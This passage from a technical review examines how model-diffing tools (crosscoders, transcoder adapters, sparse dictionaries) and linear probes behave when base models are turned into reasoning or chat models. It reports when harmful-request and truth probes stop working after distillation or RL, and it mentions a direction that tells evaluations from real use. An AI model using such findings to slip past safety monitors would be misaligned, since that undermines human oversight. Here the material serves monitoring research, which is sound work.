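Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, explain why this design favors shared features. A crosscoder is trained to reduce the error in both models, so a feature that helps with both is usually more useful than one that helps with only one. In simulations with known concepts, crosscoders consistently learned the concepts specific to one model later than the shared ones. A crosscoder, especially a small one, can therefore miss the model-specific features a researcher is looking for.

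Their alternative, the dedicated-feature crosscoder, reserves some features for each model and shares the rest. It reconstructs each model's activation using only that model's reserved features and the shared ones. In the simulations, which had 2,048 concepts, 102 of them specific to one model, this design found more of the model-specific concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, which Jiralerspong and Bricken consider acceptable in a safety audit. The researcher decides in advance how many features to reserve, so that number doesn't measure how much training added.

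Crosscoders can also err in the opposite direction. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied the original version, which penalizes each feature by its score times the summed lengths of its two directions, z(|d₁| + |d₂|). If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink d₁ to zero and leave the concept in the base model's error. The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting a shared feature in two. One shared feature with a score of 5 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10, the same total as a base-only feature and a chat-only feature with penalties of 5 each.

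To detect such cases, they take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β = the value that minimizes the sum of |βzd₂ − a|² over many tokens

They divide this by the β for the chat model. The ratio is about 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and about 1 for one equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the base model's reconstruction and on its error shows which of the two contains the feature. On Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labeled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most failed this test. A version that keeps a fixed number of the highest scores, instead of penalizing their size, largely avoided the problem. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge.

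Even a good crosscoder misses much of what training changed. Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's activations with the base model's, which changed its predictions. Adding the differences the crosscoder had learned removed 78% of that change over the first nine tokens of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers. The reconstruction errors contained at least as much information about the chat model's behavior as the learned features did. Chains of thought are much longer than these answers, so the errors may matter even more there. The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different inputs.

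### Distilled and RL-trained models

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) fitted crosscoders to three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and their base models. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and was trained on activations from the middle of the network, using equal amounts of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and ordinary text. Most features had a relative norm near 0.5, with fewer toward either extreme. The 100 features most specific to each distilled model included some for noticing a possible mistake and for checking a calculation.

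The average relative norm was highest for the 14B pair, and Baek and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger distilled models may have more unique features. But DeepSeek-AI built the two smaller distilled models on math-specialized models and the 14B one on a general model, which may have had more to learn. The average would also rise if the distilled model's activations had larger norms overall, as Minder and colleagues observed in their chat model.

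To test whether the features mattered, Baek and Tegmark removed those that were active on words like "Wait" and "Therefore" and had a relative norm above 0.5. The distilled model's scores for those words fell substantially, while the base model's hardly changed. Part of this difference comes from how the features were selected. A relative norm above 0.5 means that a feature's direction is longer in the distilled model, so removing it takes more away from that model's activations. The experiment shows that the features influence the distilled model's choice of words, but it is weaker evidence that the base model lacks them, especially since this crosscoder used the kind of penalty that makes some shared features look exclusive to one model.

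Shi and colleagues compared training methods more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same data with either SFT or reinforcement learning, then fitted crosscoders to each resulting model and its base. After SFT, a substantial number of features had a relative norm above 0.8. After reinforcement learning, very few features had a relative norm near either extreme. A crosscoder fitted jointly to the base, SFT and reinforcement-learned models showed the same pattern, as did a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These crosscoders also used the problematic penalty, so the individual counts may be too high, but this doesn't obviously explain the large difference between SFT and reinforcement learning.

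The same study's experiments with disabling and amplifying a small set of features are less convincing. Shi and colleagues disabled the features only on questions that the RL-trained model had answered correctly, and amplified them only on questions that the base model had answered incorrectly, so any disruption could only lower accuracy in the first experiment and raise it in the second. Amplification fixed between 12.5% and 55.6% of the base model's errors, depending on the model and test, but switching to a different answer at random would fix a third of the errors on a four-option test. Amplifying random features would show how much of the gain was specific to the chosen ones.

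Another way to look for what reasoning training adds is to fit a dictionary to the finished model and run it on other versions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) takes a dictionary from the end of an RLVR run and applies it to models trained only on easy, medium or hard problems. Hard problems were those the base model had failed in all eight attempts. In the run on hard problems, 35 features became more closely associated with reasoning words but did not do so in the other runs, compared with 5 such features for easy problems and 4 for medium ones.

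The paper says hard problems can induce "qualitatively new" features, which would bear on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds ability. But the experiment shows only that certain features became more associated with those words, and the base model may already have had directions for those features. Hard problems also gave the worst results of the three, and some of the features they strengthened were for LaTeX subscripts and the letters naming points in geometry problems.

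### One feature for tool use

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) used dedicated-feature crosscoders to look for what reinforcement learning adds. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B, a version that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to think and then request a tool in a fixed format. That training focused on tool use, not math.

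They fitted 48 crosscoders, 36 with dedicated features and 12 standard ones. These differed in the total number of features (8,192 or 16,384), the number active at once (45, 90 or 160), the share reserved for each model (3%, 5% or 10%) and the sparsity penalty. The training text was half general web pages and half tool-use examples. Their main measure, tool correctness, counts an answer as correct if it calls a tool whose name approximately matches one in the prompt, whether or not that tool suits the request.

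In the first experiment, Shportko and colleagues replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions. The RL-trained model's score rose with all 48 crosscoders, from 19% to an average of 50.1%, even though a reconstruction contains less information than the original. The researchers suggest that the limit on active features removes noise. A simpler possibility is that the crosscoders pull activations toward those typical of a tool call, because they learned from so many tool-use examples. This could also explain why the base model's score rose from 0% to 6.8%, though it never produced the required format. The researchers attribute that rise to tool-use information in the shared features.

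For the causal test, they multiplied chosen features' contributions to the RL-trained model's activations by a factor α:

x → x + (α − 1)zd

They tried different numbers of features and values of α on 40 prompts. At layer 13, the best results were:

| Features amplified | Number of features | Gain in tool correctness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the RL-trained model | 1 | 65.0 points | 47.9 to 82.1 |
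| Shared, same crosscoder | 38 | 62.5 points | 43.8 to 81.2 |
| Standard crosscoder | 1 | 47.5 points | 27.0 to 68.0 |
| Standard crosscoder | 33 | 70.0 points | 53.5 to 86.5 |

At seven of the nine layers tested, a single reserved feature had an effect of at least 35 points. But the shared features had nearly as large an effect when amplified together, so the reserved feature is a convenient way to control tool use, but not the only feature involved. Shportko and colleagues similarly describe the reserved part as a filter that concentrates model-specific information without isolating it. The feature responds to the markers around tool calls and responses, which suggests that it has more to do with the format than with choosing a tool.

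The 65-point gain probably overstates the effect, because it is the best result from many settings and Shportko and colleagues didn't repeat the test on new prompts. The baseline is also unclear. A gain of 65 points requires a starting score of 35% or less, but this crosscoder's reconstructions alone scored 57% in the first experiment. If the baseline was the unmodified model, reconstruction may account for part of the gain.

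The one example Shportko and colleagues print raises a more basic doubt about what their experiment measures. The prompt lists seven tools but apparently contains no request. The model reasonably responds by asking what the user wants, which counts as a failure. With the feature amplified, the model makes up a request to split a list and calls the tool for that, which counts as a success. If many of the prompts are like this one, the experiment measures how readily the model calls a tool, whether or not anyone has asked it to. Shportko and colleagues say that they measured a propensity and not a new ability, and that they didn't try to find the prompt that would get the most tool use out of the base model.

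The experiment also doesn't show that the RL-trained model needs this feature to make tool calls. That would require the reverse test of removing the feature and checking whether the calls stop. No one ran an ordinary base dictionary on the RL-trained model either, to see whether that dictionary already had a similar feature.

### Fitting a dictionary to the difference

A crosscoder has to represent everything two models share before it can represent how they differ. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) avoid this with an adapter that learns only how the reasoning model's MLP differs from the base model's. The adapter is a transcoder, a dictionary that imitates what an MLP computes instead of reconstructing an activation.

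They start with the reasoning model and replace the MLP in every layer with the base model's. The attention layers, which move information between tokens, stay as they are. If x is the residual stream entering a layer, the modified layer computes

h = x + reasoning model's attention(x)

output = h + base MLP(h) + T(h)

where the adapter is

T(h) = D·ReLU(Eh + b) + c

Each row of E determines when one adapter feature is active, and the matching column of D is the vector that feature adds to the base MLP's output. If the two MLPs behaved identically, the adapter could output zero everywhere.

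Training changes only the adapters. It penalizes differences between the modified model and the reasoning model, both in their next-token predictions and in their activations at each layer. Another penalty, the bridging loss, compares the reasoning model's predictions with those produced by running the early layers of one model and the late layers of the other. This keeps each adapter compatible with the real layers around it. A final penalty on the features' total activity keeps most of them inactive.

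Hu and colleagues fitted adapters to two pairs of models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, a mixed model. They trained the adapters for both pairs on 50,000 chains of thought by QwQ-32B. The 7B adapters average 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical dictionaries that reconstruct everything, so the difference between the two models' MLPs seems to be much simpler than the MLPs themselves.

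On text by the distilled 7B model, the base model's most likely next token differed from the distilled model's 39.2% of the time. When the distilled model was given the base model's MLPs without adapters, its top token differed from the original's 28.5% of the time. The sparsest adapters cut this to 13.6% and the densest to 9.2%. Fine-tuning the whole MLPs on the same text as the adapters still left 8.5%, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from training on QwQ-32B's text when the distilled model had learned from DeepSeek-R1. With QwQ-32B itself, which had written the training text, the adapted model scored almost as well as the original on reasoning benchmarks and wrote answers of similar length.

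Without adapters, the models that combined the reasoning model's attention with base MLPs showed little sign of reasoning, so changes to attention aren't enough by themselves. Those changes may still be necessary, because the adapted models keep them too. The adapter's features don't include anything that training added to attention.

### What the adapter features respond to

The detailed analysis covers only the distilled 7B model and uses an adapter with 1.4 active features per token. GPT-5-mini classified each feature based on the text that activated it and the tokens it promoted. About 48% looked like general language features, for punctuation or common words, and 37% were for technical content in math, science or code. Only 9% were for behavior typical of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or revisiting an assumption. The published counts imply that these percentages are of about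 175,000 of the adapter's 229,000 features. The rest may hardly ever have been active.

Distillation did not necessarily add 84,000 general language features. Hu and colleagues caution that an adapter feature may reflect an old computation whose result the model now writes in a slightly rotated or rescaled direction. Suppose the base MLP adds 3 units of a direction u at every integral sign, and after training it adds 3 units of a direction 5 degrees away from u. The difference is a vector of length 0.26, almost perpendicular to u. The adapter needs a feature to represent this difference, and that feature will be active on integral signs and look like new knowledge of calculus. But the score of a frozen probe that reads u would fall only from 3 to 2.99.

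An adapter feature therefore shows that an MLP's output changed on certain inputs, but not that the base model's dictionary fails on them, since the dictionary could still represent most of a slightly rotated output. Running the dictionary on the same tokens would help to check whether it does.

Hu and colleagues also measured what each group of features contributes. The starting point in the table is the distilled model with base MLPs, and the figures are averages over three math benchmarks and one science benchmark. The 811 "template" features are active mainly on the formatting tokens around the user's question and at the start of the chain of thought.

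| Adapter features included | Accuracy | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4% | 1,237 |
| Template only | 46.5% | 1,504 |
| Template and technical | 47.8% | 1,787 |
| Template and general language | 48.5% | 2,402 |
| Template and reasoning | 49.6% | 4,233 |
| All except reasoning | 52.3% | 2,794 |
| All | 55.2% | 7,216 |

Hu and colleagues emphasize that reasoning features mostly affect length, whereas the other two groups have a larger effect on accuracy relative to their effect on length. But the reasoning features also have the largest absolute effect on accuracy, despite being the smallest of the three groups. The differences in accuracy between the groups are small and may not mean much.

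The increase from 29.4% to 46.5% in the second row makes up about two-thirds of the total gain. Without adapters, nearly a third of the answers broke down into repetition, and the template features seem to be needed for coherent output. Some of the increase may also come from the constant c that every adapter adds. Either way, much of what the adapters restore is probably the ability to keep writing coherently rather than reasoning skill.

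### Hesitation words

Hu and colleagues traced why the modified model wrote "Wait" after it had already reached the right answer, 70, to a competition problem. The largest contributions came from features that directly promote hesitation words. Those features depended on the template features and on information from the base model's own layers, but on hardly any other adapter features. The answer "70" made no meaningful contribution, and no adapter feature seemed to check the work or represent doubt.

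They then collected every feature of these two kinds. They found 4,812 with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens each feature promoted most. Adding the 811 template features brought the total to about 5,600, or 2.5% of the adapter. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Accuracy held up on three of the four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, the 2025 AIME.

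Adding only these features to the model with base MLPs restored the full rate of "wait" and about three-quarters of the length. Either group alone had much less effect. The template features produced 0.2 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, and the hesitation features produced 1.5. Changing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect than changing the chosen 5,600.

The effect on length and the interaction between the two groups are better evidence of a real mechanism than the drop in "wait", which is expected because the removed features were chosen for promoting that word. Hu and colleagues also suppressed the features in the original distilled model by adding a negated adapter at half strength. This shortened answers too, but accuracy fell somewhat more.

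A dictionary trained on the base model might detect the conditions that lead a reasoning model to hesitate better than it detects the hesitation itself. The features that lead the model to write "wait" are at least partly new, so the dictionary may lack them. But the information that triggers those features seems to come largely from computation the base model already did. Consistent with this, other researchers found a backtracking direction in a base model.

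These findings have not been tested on a model trained only by reinforcement learning, and they may not carry over. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL-trained and distilled models learn fundamentally different things, and that QwQ-32B resembles the distilled ones. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B has the same base model as QwQ-32B, so fitting adapters to it would give a fairly direct comparison. Each 32B adapter took a little over eight days to train on three H200 GPUs.

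### Dictionaries trained on DeepSeek-R1

Goodfire took the most straightforward approach and fitted dictionaries to the reasoning model alone. It trained two on DeepSeek-R1, a mixed model, using varied reasoning problems for one and math for the other. The dictionaries include features for behaviors typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, and ordinary features, such as division. The dictionaries and the examples that activate each feature are public.

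Steering with these features revealed two oddities. The first, noted earlier, is that steering has to wait until DeepSeek-R1 has written its usual opening. More than 95% of its English chains of thought begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats the opening as part of the prompt. The activations support this to some extent. In other models, tokens with unusually large activations tend to occur at the start of a response, but in DeepSeek-R1 they also occur near the end of the opening. The mix of active features also changes after the opening, and again at the final answer.

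In tests of a reused dictionary, excluding only the first token of a response may not keep outliers from dominating the average reconstruction error.

The second oddity is that when some features were steered too strongly, DeepSeek-R1 went back to its original behavior, and became incoherent only at higher strengths. Most models instead become fixated on the amplified concept and then incoherent. Goodfire hypothesizes that DeepSeek-R1 recognizes its own confusion and corrects course, as it does when a line of reasoning fails. If so, unwanted behavior could be harder to suppress in reasoning models than in other models. But the later layers may respond to a feature only within its usual range, which would explain the result without self-correction.

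Goodfire hadn't seen either effect in models without reasoning training, but it also hadn't steered any other model this large. It didn't systematically study how often the effects occur. Repeating the experiments on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has the same size and architecture, would help show whether reasoning training is responsible.

The same comparison is missing for the features. A native dictionary is clearly useful because it gives researchers a backtracking feature they can inspect and steer with, but it doesn't show which features reasoning training added. Goodfire didn't fit a dictionary to DeepSeek-V3-Base, so its results don't show whether a base dictionary would have had a similar feature. A fair comparison would require fitting the base dictionary on the same reasoning text.

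## Whether probes trained on a base model still classify correctly

A probe reads only one direction in a model's activations, so it can keep working on a reasoning model even if a base model's dictionary misses much of what training added. In the most thorough test, probes for harmful requests ranked prompts about as accurately on distilled reasoning models as on their own base models. The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed, and there is much less of it. Probes also seem to transfer well when they read the text a model is judging, and less well when they read the position where it forms its answer.

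### Harmful-request probes on distilled models

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill version and the original developer's chat version. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests, with alarming words in both groups. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and "How can I kill a person?" is its unsafe counterpart.

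Tsatsos averaged each prompt's activations over its last eight tokens at one layer, then fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, to these averages. The prompts fell into eight groups, each combining a type of safe prompt with the unsafe prompts that share its vocabulary. Tsatsos trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each group, so the training data never included the kind of prompt being tested. The layer was also chosen using only the training groups.

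The table gives the average AUC over the eight tests. The last column gives the angle between the two models' safety directions. A model's safety direction is its average activation on unsafe prompts minus its average activation on safe ones.

| Base model | Successor | Base probe on base model | Base probe on successor | Native probe on successor | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
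| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

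The safety direction rotated by 17° to 35°, yet moving the probe to a successor model changed its AUC by only −0.011 to +0.027. The change in AUC had no clear relation to the angle. The choice of layer also mattered little. When Tsatsos repeated the comparison at every layer with a simpler classifier, the largest drop in AUC was 0.030.

These figures don't rule out a small loss. With only 450 prompts, the confidence intervals for the distilled models extend as low as −0.045, and they are somewhat too narrow because the eight tests share most of their training data. The agreement among four model families is stronger evidence than any single interval.

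The frozen probe had a lower AUC than the native probe in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. This gap isn't visible in the headline figures because harmful requests became slightly easier to detect in the successors, and the frozen probe captured only part of that improvement. Refitting would have raised AUC by at most about 0.03, which may or may not justify collecting new data.

### New prompts and old thresholds

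Tsatsos also tested the probes on 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse too much. Another 500 prompts were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, such as a request for tips on staying healthy.

Separating the toxic requests from the benign ones that sound harmful was much harder than classifying the XSTest prompts. On the base models, the probes' AUCs ranged from 0.669 to 0.840. Moving the probes to the distilled models changed their AUCs by −0.015 to +0.042, and moving them to the chat models raised their AUCs by 0.011 to 0.053. The frozen probes stayed within about 0.02 of the native ones on the distilled models, but were about 0.06 behind on two of the chat models. Refitting would therefore have helped most on the chat models, even though they had rotated less on average.

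Using a probe as an alarm also requires a threshold, and the natural one for logistic regression is a score of zero, where the estimated probability of harm is one half. At that threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests, at most 3% of the ordinary instructions, and 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those benign requests. Since the AUCs hardly changed, distillation seems to have raised the scores overall. Someone who reused both the probe and its threshold would therefore still rank requests about as well, but would get many more false alarms.

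A threshold set on one group of prompts can fail on another even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a threshold on XSTest that caught 90% of its unsafe prompts, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

A probe that responds mainly to alarming vocabulary should transfer, because every descendant of a model still has to represent the words in its prompt. To check whether the probes were detecting more than wording, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the prompt text alone. The best of them, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, and the probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On that test, the probes detected something beyond the wording that survived distillation.

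On OR-Bench the text classifier scored 0.640, and the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The advantage was smallest on Llama-3.1-8B, where the confidence intervals overlap. Transfer on that model and those prompts is weak evidence that distillation preserved a concept of harm, since a classifier with no access to the model does almost as well. Tsatsos also did not test whether the models' own behavior depends on these directions. The labels describe what a well-calibrated model should refuse rather than what these models actually refuse.

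### Why a 35° rotation does so little damage

Tsatsos compares the results with what simple geometry predicts. Suppose a probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves with the same spread, σ, and averages d′σ apart. The number d′ is then the separation between the classes in units of their spread. AUC is the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one. The difference between two such scores has an average of d′σ and a spread of σ√2, so

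AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Reversing the formula turns any measured AUC into a separation:

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Now suppose the activations themselves form two round clouds, equally wide in every direction. The best probe points straight from the center of one cloud to the center of the other. A probe at an angle θ to that line sees the centers closer together by a factor of cos θ, but the clouds look just as wide as before because they are round. Therefore

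separation kept = frozen probe's d′ / native probe's d′ = cos θ

Cosines fall slowly at first. A rotation of 30° leaves 87% of the separation, and even 60° leaves half.

Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled successor have the largest rotation in the study, 35.1°. The native probe's AUC of 0.930 corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. Multiplying that d′ by cos 35.1° (0.818) gives 1.71, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.886. So even if the rotation had its full predicted effect, it would lower the AUC by only about 0.044.

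The frozen probe did slightly better than that. Its AUC of 0.897 corresponds to a d′ of 1.79, and 1.79/2.09 is about 0.86. Tsatsos reports 0.88 because he calculates this ratio for each of the eight tests and then averages the results, whereas the 0.86 here is calculated from the average AUCs.

On all four distilled models, the probe kept more separation than the angle predicts, by 6 to 16 percentage points in Tsatsos's figures and 4 to 16 when calculated from the average AUCs. One possible reason is that real activations spread more in some directions than in others. For example, the classes might differ by 3 units along a direction u, where each class has a spread of 1, and by 2 units along a perpendicular direction v, where the spread is 10. The large spread along v hides the difference there, so a well-fitted probe relies almost entirely on u. If training then removes the difference along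 v, the safety direction turns from (3, 2) to (3, 0), a rotation of 34°. The formula predicts a loss of 17% of the separation, but the probe loses almost none because it hardly used v.

Tsatsos offers the same general explanation, that part of the rotation lies in directions perpendicular to the probe, but treats the pattern as exploratory. The pattern rests on four values with wide uncertainty and doesn't appear consistently in the chat models.

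The rotation isn't specific to safety, either. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. Most of the controls came from splitting the eight groups of prompts arbitrarily into two sets of four. Distillation rotated these directions about as far as the safety direction, and it rotated the one for prompt length further in every family. Distillation therefore seems to rotate directions in general by about 30°, so a rotation of that size is not by itself a reason to discard a probe.

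All of this concerns one recipe for distillation and short prompts. Tsatsos never applied the probes to the distilled models' chains of thought.

### SimpleRL-Zoo models that barely moved

An early version of Tsatsos's experiment included a SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from each base model using only GRPO. On XSTest prompts, the average cosine similarity between these models' activations and the base models' was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The distance between the two activations was 0.6% to 1.8% of their length. The safety directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.999, and no probe's AUC changed by more than 0.002.

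Tsatsos draws no conclusion about reinforcement learning from this run, because the models changed too little to test whether a probe still works on a changed model. The run is also less fully documented, since Tsatsos didn't note which of the three SimpleRL-Zoo models for Qwen2.5-Math-7B it used.

An AUC change of 0.002 is small enough, though, that someone could reuse a harmful-request probe on a SimpleRL-Zoo model. It also fits the tiny drift that most studies find after reinforcement learning. But these models trained only on math problems, which are far from prompts about harm. The activations might move much more after a longer run, or on the kind of text the model was rewarded for writing.

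### The text and the answer

A probe can read activations at any token, and a study of chat and reasoning models suggests that the choice of token strongly affects transfer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave German texts to six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and to their post-trained versions, and asked whether a human or an AI had written each text. Probes read either the average activation over the text or the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

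To measure transfer, Laubrock trained a probe on one version of a model, tested it on the other, and subtracted its d′ from that of a native probe, which was trained on the version being tested. On the text, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last token, the loss grew with depth and averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 in the top third of the layers, depending on the model and the texts. For a probe with a native d′ of 2.5, a loss of 1.3 lowers the AUC from 0.96 to 0.80. Under the round-cloud formula, a rotation of about 61° would have the same effect.

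The good result on the text is partly due to easy tests. On two of the three text collections, most of the probes already classified nearly everything correctly, so a loss would be hard to detect. The third, short chat messages, was hard enough to be informative, and the largest loss on it was 0.16. Laubrock also rescaled each model's activations using that model's own averages and spreads. This is more lenient than Tsatsos's method, which keeps the base model's scaling, so Laubrock's figures measure only whether the direction survived and can't be used to assess thresholds.

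One reason the two positions differ is that a transformer's activations at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In most of Laubrock's prompts, the question comes after the text, so the activations on the text can't depend on the question. The result of whatever a model does to turn the text into an answer has to reach the final token, and post-training is meant to change how models answer.

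Laubrock tested this by copying activations between versions of a model. In Apertus, an open Swiss model, the base version's answers about textbook summaries weakly separated human from AI texts, with a d′ of 0.43, and the SFT version's answers didn't separate them at all. Copying the SFT version's activations for the text into the middle of the base model left its d′ at 0.43. Copying the activations for the question and answer cue instead lowered it to −0.42, which was worse than the SFT version. The text's activations carried part of the difference in the lower layers, but by the middle of the model the difference was in how the model used the text.

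Post-training sometimes changes how a model represents the text. Laubrock also asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, SFT greatly improved the answers. Copying only the statement's activations from the SFT version into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of that improvement.

A "truth" probe fitted to a base model may detect something simpler than truth, and a transfer test on similar prompts would miss this because the probe could transfer perfectly and still be wrong. Using the same statements, Laubrock fitted truth probes to the simple ones without negation and applied them to the negated ones in the same model. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes ranked the negated statements backward, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43, or AUCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. They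 had apparently learned whether a city and a country belong together, and ignored the "not". Probes fitted the same way after SFT ranked the negated statements correctly, weakly in OLMo 2 and almost perfectly in Apertus.

A training experiment shows that the answer position changes easily. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 added questions about who wrote a news article. When the added questions had random labels, the model learned nothing valid about authorship and answered questions about newspaper texts as poorly as before. Yet probes at the last token, the answer position, lost 0.86 of d′ when moved between the base and fine-tuned models. They lost 0.22 when the training data contained no such questions and 2.09 when the labels were correct. Probes on the text transferred almost perfectly in every case but one, where the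 loss was 0.15. A frozen probe at the answer position can therefore fail even when the model's answers have hardly changed.

Tsatsos's prompts were requests with no question after them about whether they were harmful. The probes therefore read the end of a text, and their good transfer agrees with what Laubrock found at that position. If a monitor's prompt ends with a question and its probe reads the last token, the probe will probably need refitting more often. However, Laubrock doesn't report probe transfer for a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, so it isn't clear that such training reorganizes the answer position in the same way.

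### The largest change comes at supervised fine-tuning

OLMo's developers release a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see during which stage a change happens. The stages are usually SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers, and then reinforcement learning.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studies a simple memory task at successive stages of training. The prompt assigns a one-word task to each of several names, adds some distracting text, and then asks for the task that belongs to one name. A probe at the last token must pick the right word from 25 candidates. On OLMo-2-7B, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 on the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then leveled off through DPO and the final stage of RLVR. The model's own errors fell from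 194 in 400 attempts to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO, and 48 after RLVR.

These figures are weak evidence on whether a base-model probe can be reused, because Ravulapalli and Chadha say only that they used the same instrument throughout, not whether they refitted the probe at each stage. The steep rise makes refitting more likely, since a probe frozen on the base model would not normally gain 17 points from a change in the model. If they did refit it, the information became easier to read at SFT, and RLVR made little further difference.

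Work on another property points to the same stage. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary use at each training stage of OLMo 3. They subtracted the average activations on 16 prompts that mention an AI evaluator from those on 16 that mention a real user. The directions after SFT, after DPO and in the final Think model, a mixed reasoning model, had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. Their cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 (about 44°) at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 (about 34°) at 32 billion.

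Heidari and colleagues derived a new direction at every stage, so they didn't test a frozen probe. If the cosines are accurate, a probe fitted after SFT should work almost unchanged on the finished reasoning model. For a probe fitted to the base model, the rotation would be at least as large as most of those in Tsatsos's study. The cosines need some caution because they come from unscaled activations, in which a few very large coordinates can dominate. Tsatsos also calculated unscaled cosines, and for one pair of models they ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were included.

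Whether post-training makes a property easier to read depends on the property. According to *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes for truth make fewer errors on post-trained versions of OLMo 3 than on the base model, however many labeled examples they are trained on. That agrees with the higher AUCs of Tsatsos's native probes. But in four of the six model families Laubrock tested, native last-token probes for authorship did worse on at least one collection of texts after post-training.

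### A frozen probe during reinforcement learning on code

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested a frozen probe, fitted to the base model, throughout a GRPO run that rewarded correct code. Most of this literature lacks such an experiment. The run appears to be Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. On the same memory task, the frozen probe's accuracy fell steadily from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792.

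By this comparison, about half of the frozen probe's drop in performance came from reusing it. The rest also affected the native probe, so the information had become harder to read linearly. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the gap doesn't separate rotation from other changes. Still, this is the clearest sign that reinforcement learning alone can make a probe outdated, as other researchers have found for LoRA fine-tuning.

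This result is measured differently from the SimpleRL-Zoo result, where no AUC changed by more than 0.002, so the two may conflict less than they appear to. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks an example of one class above an example of the other, while this probe is correct only when it ranks the right word above every rival. Suppose there are nine serious rivals and the probe beats each with the same independent probability. That probability would have to be 0.984 for an accuracy of 0.864, and 0.963 for an accuracy of 0.714. A drop of about 0.02, which would look minor as an AUC, therefore lowers accuracy by 15 points.

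The token position also differs, since Ravulapalli and Chadha read the last token of a question, where Laubrock's probes transferred worst. The amount of training probably matters too, since the code run lasted up to 2,400 steps. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and no one has varied them separately. Testing Tsatsos's harmful-request probes on the same OLMo checkpoints would be a good start.

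There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on this one run. Elsewhere in the paper, Ravulapalli and Chadha report that a refitted probe showed no trend during the same kind of training, while the model's own accuracy on a ten-name version of the task fell from 0.590 to 0.510. That analysis used five checkpoints, and with five, only a perfectly consistent rise or fall would be statistically significant. The p-values reported for the frozen and refitted probes, however, imply seven checkpoints. The two analyses may therefore have used different checkpoints or numbers of names, but the paper doesn't reconcile them, and the underlying data aren't yet public.

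### A direction for reasoning before and after GRPO

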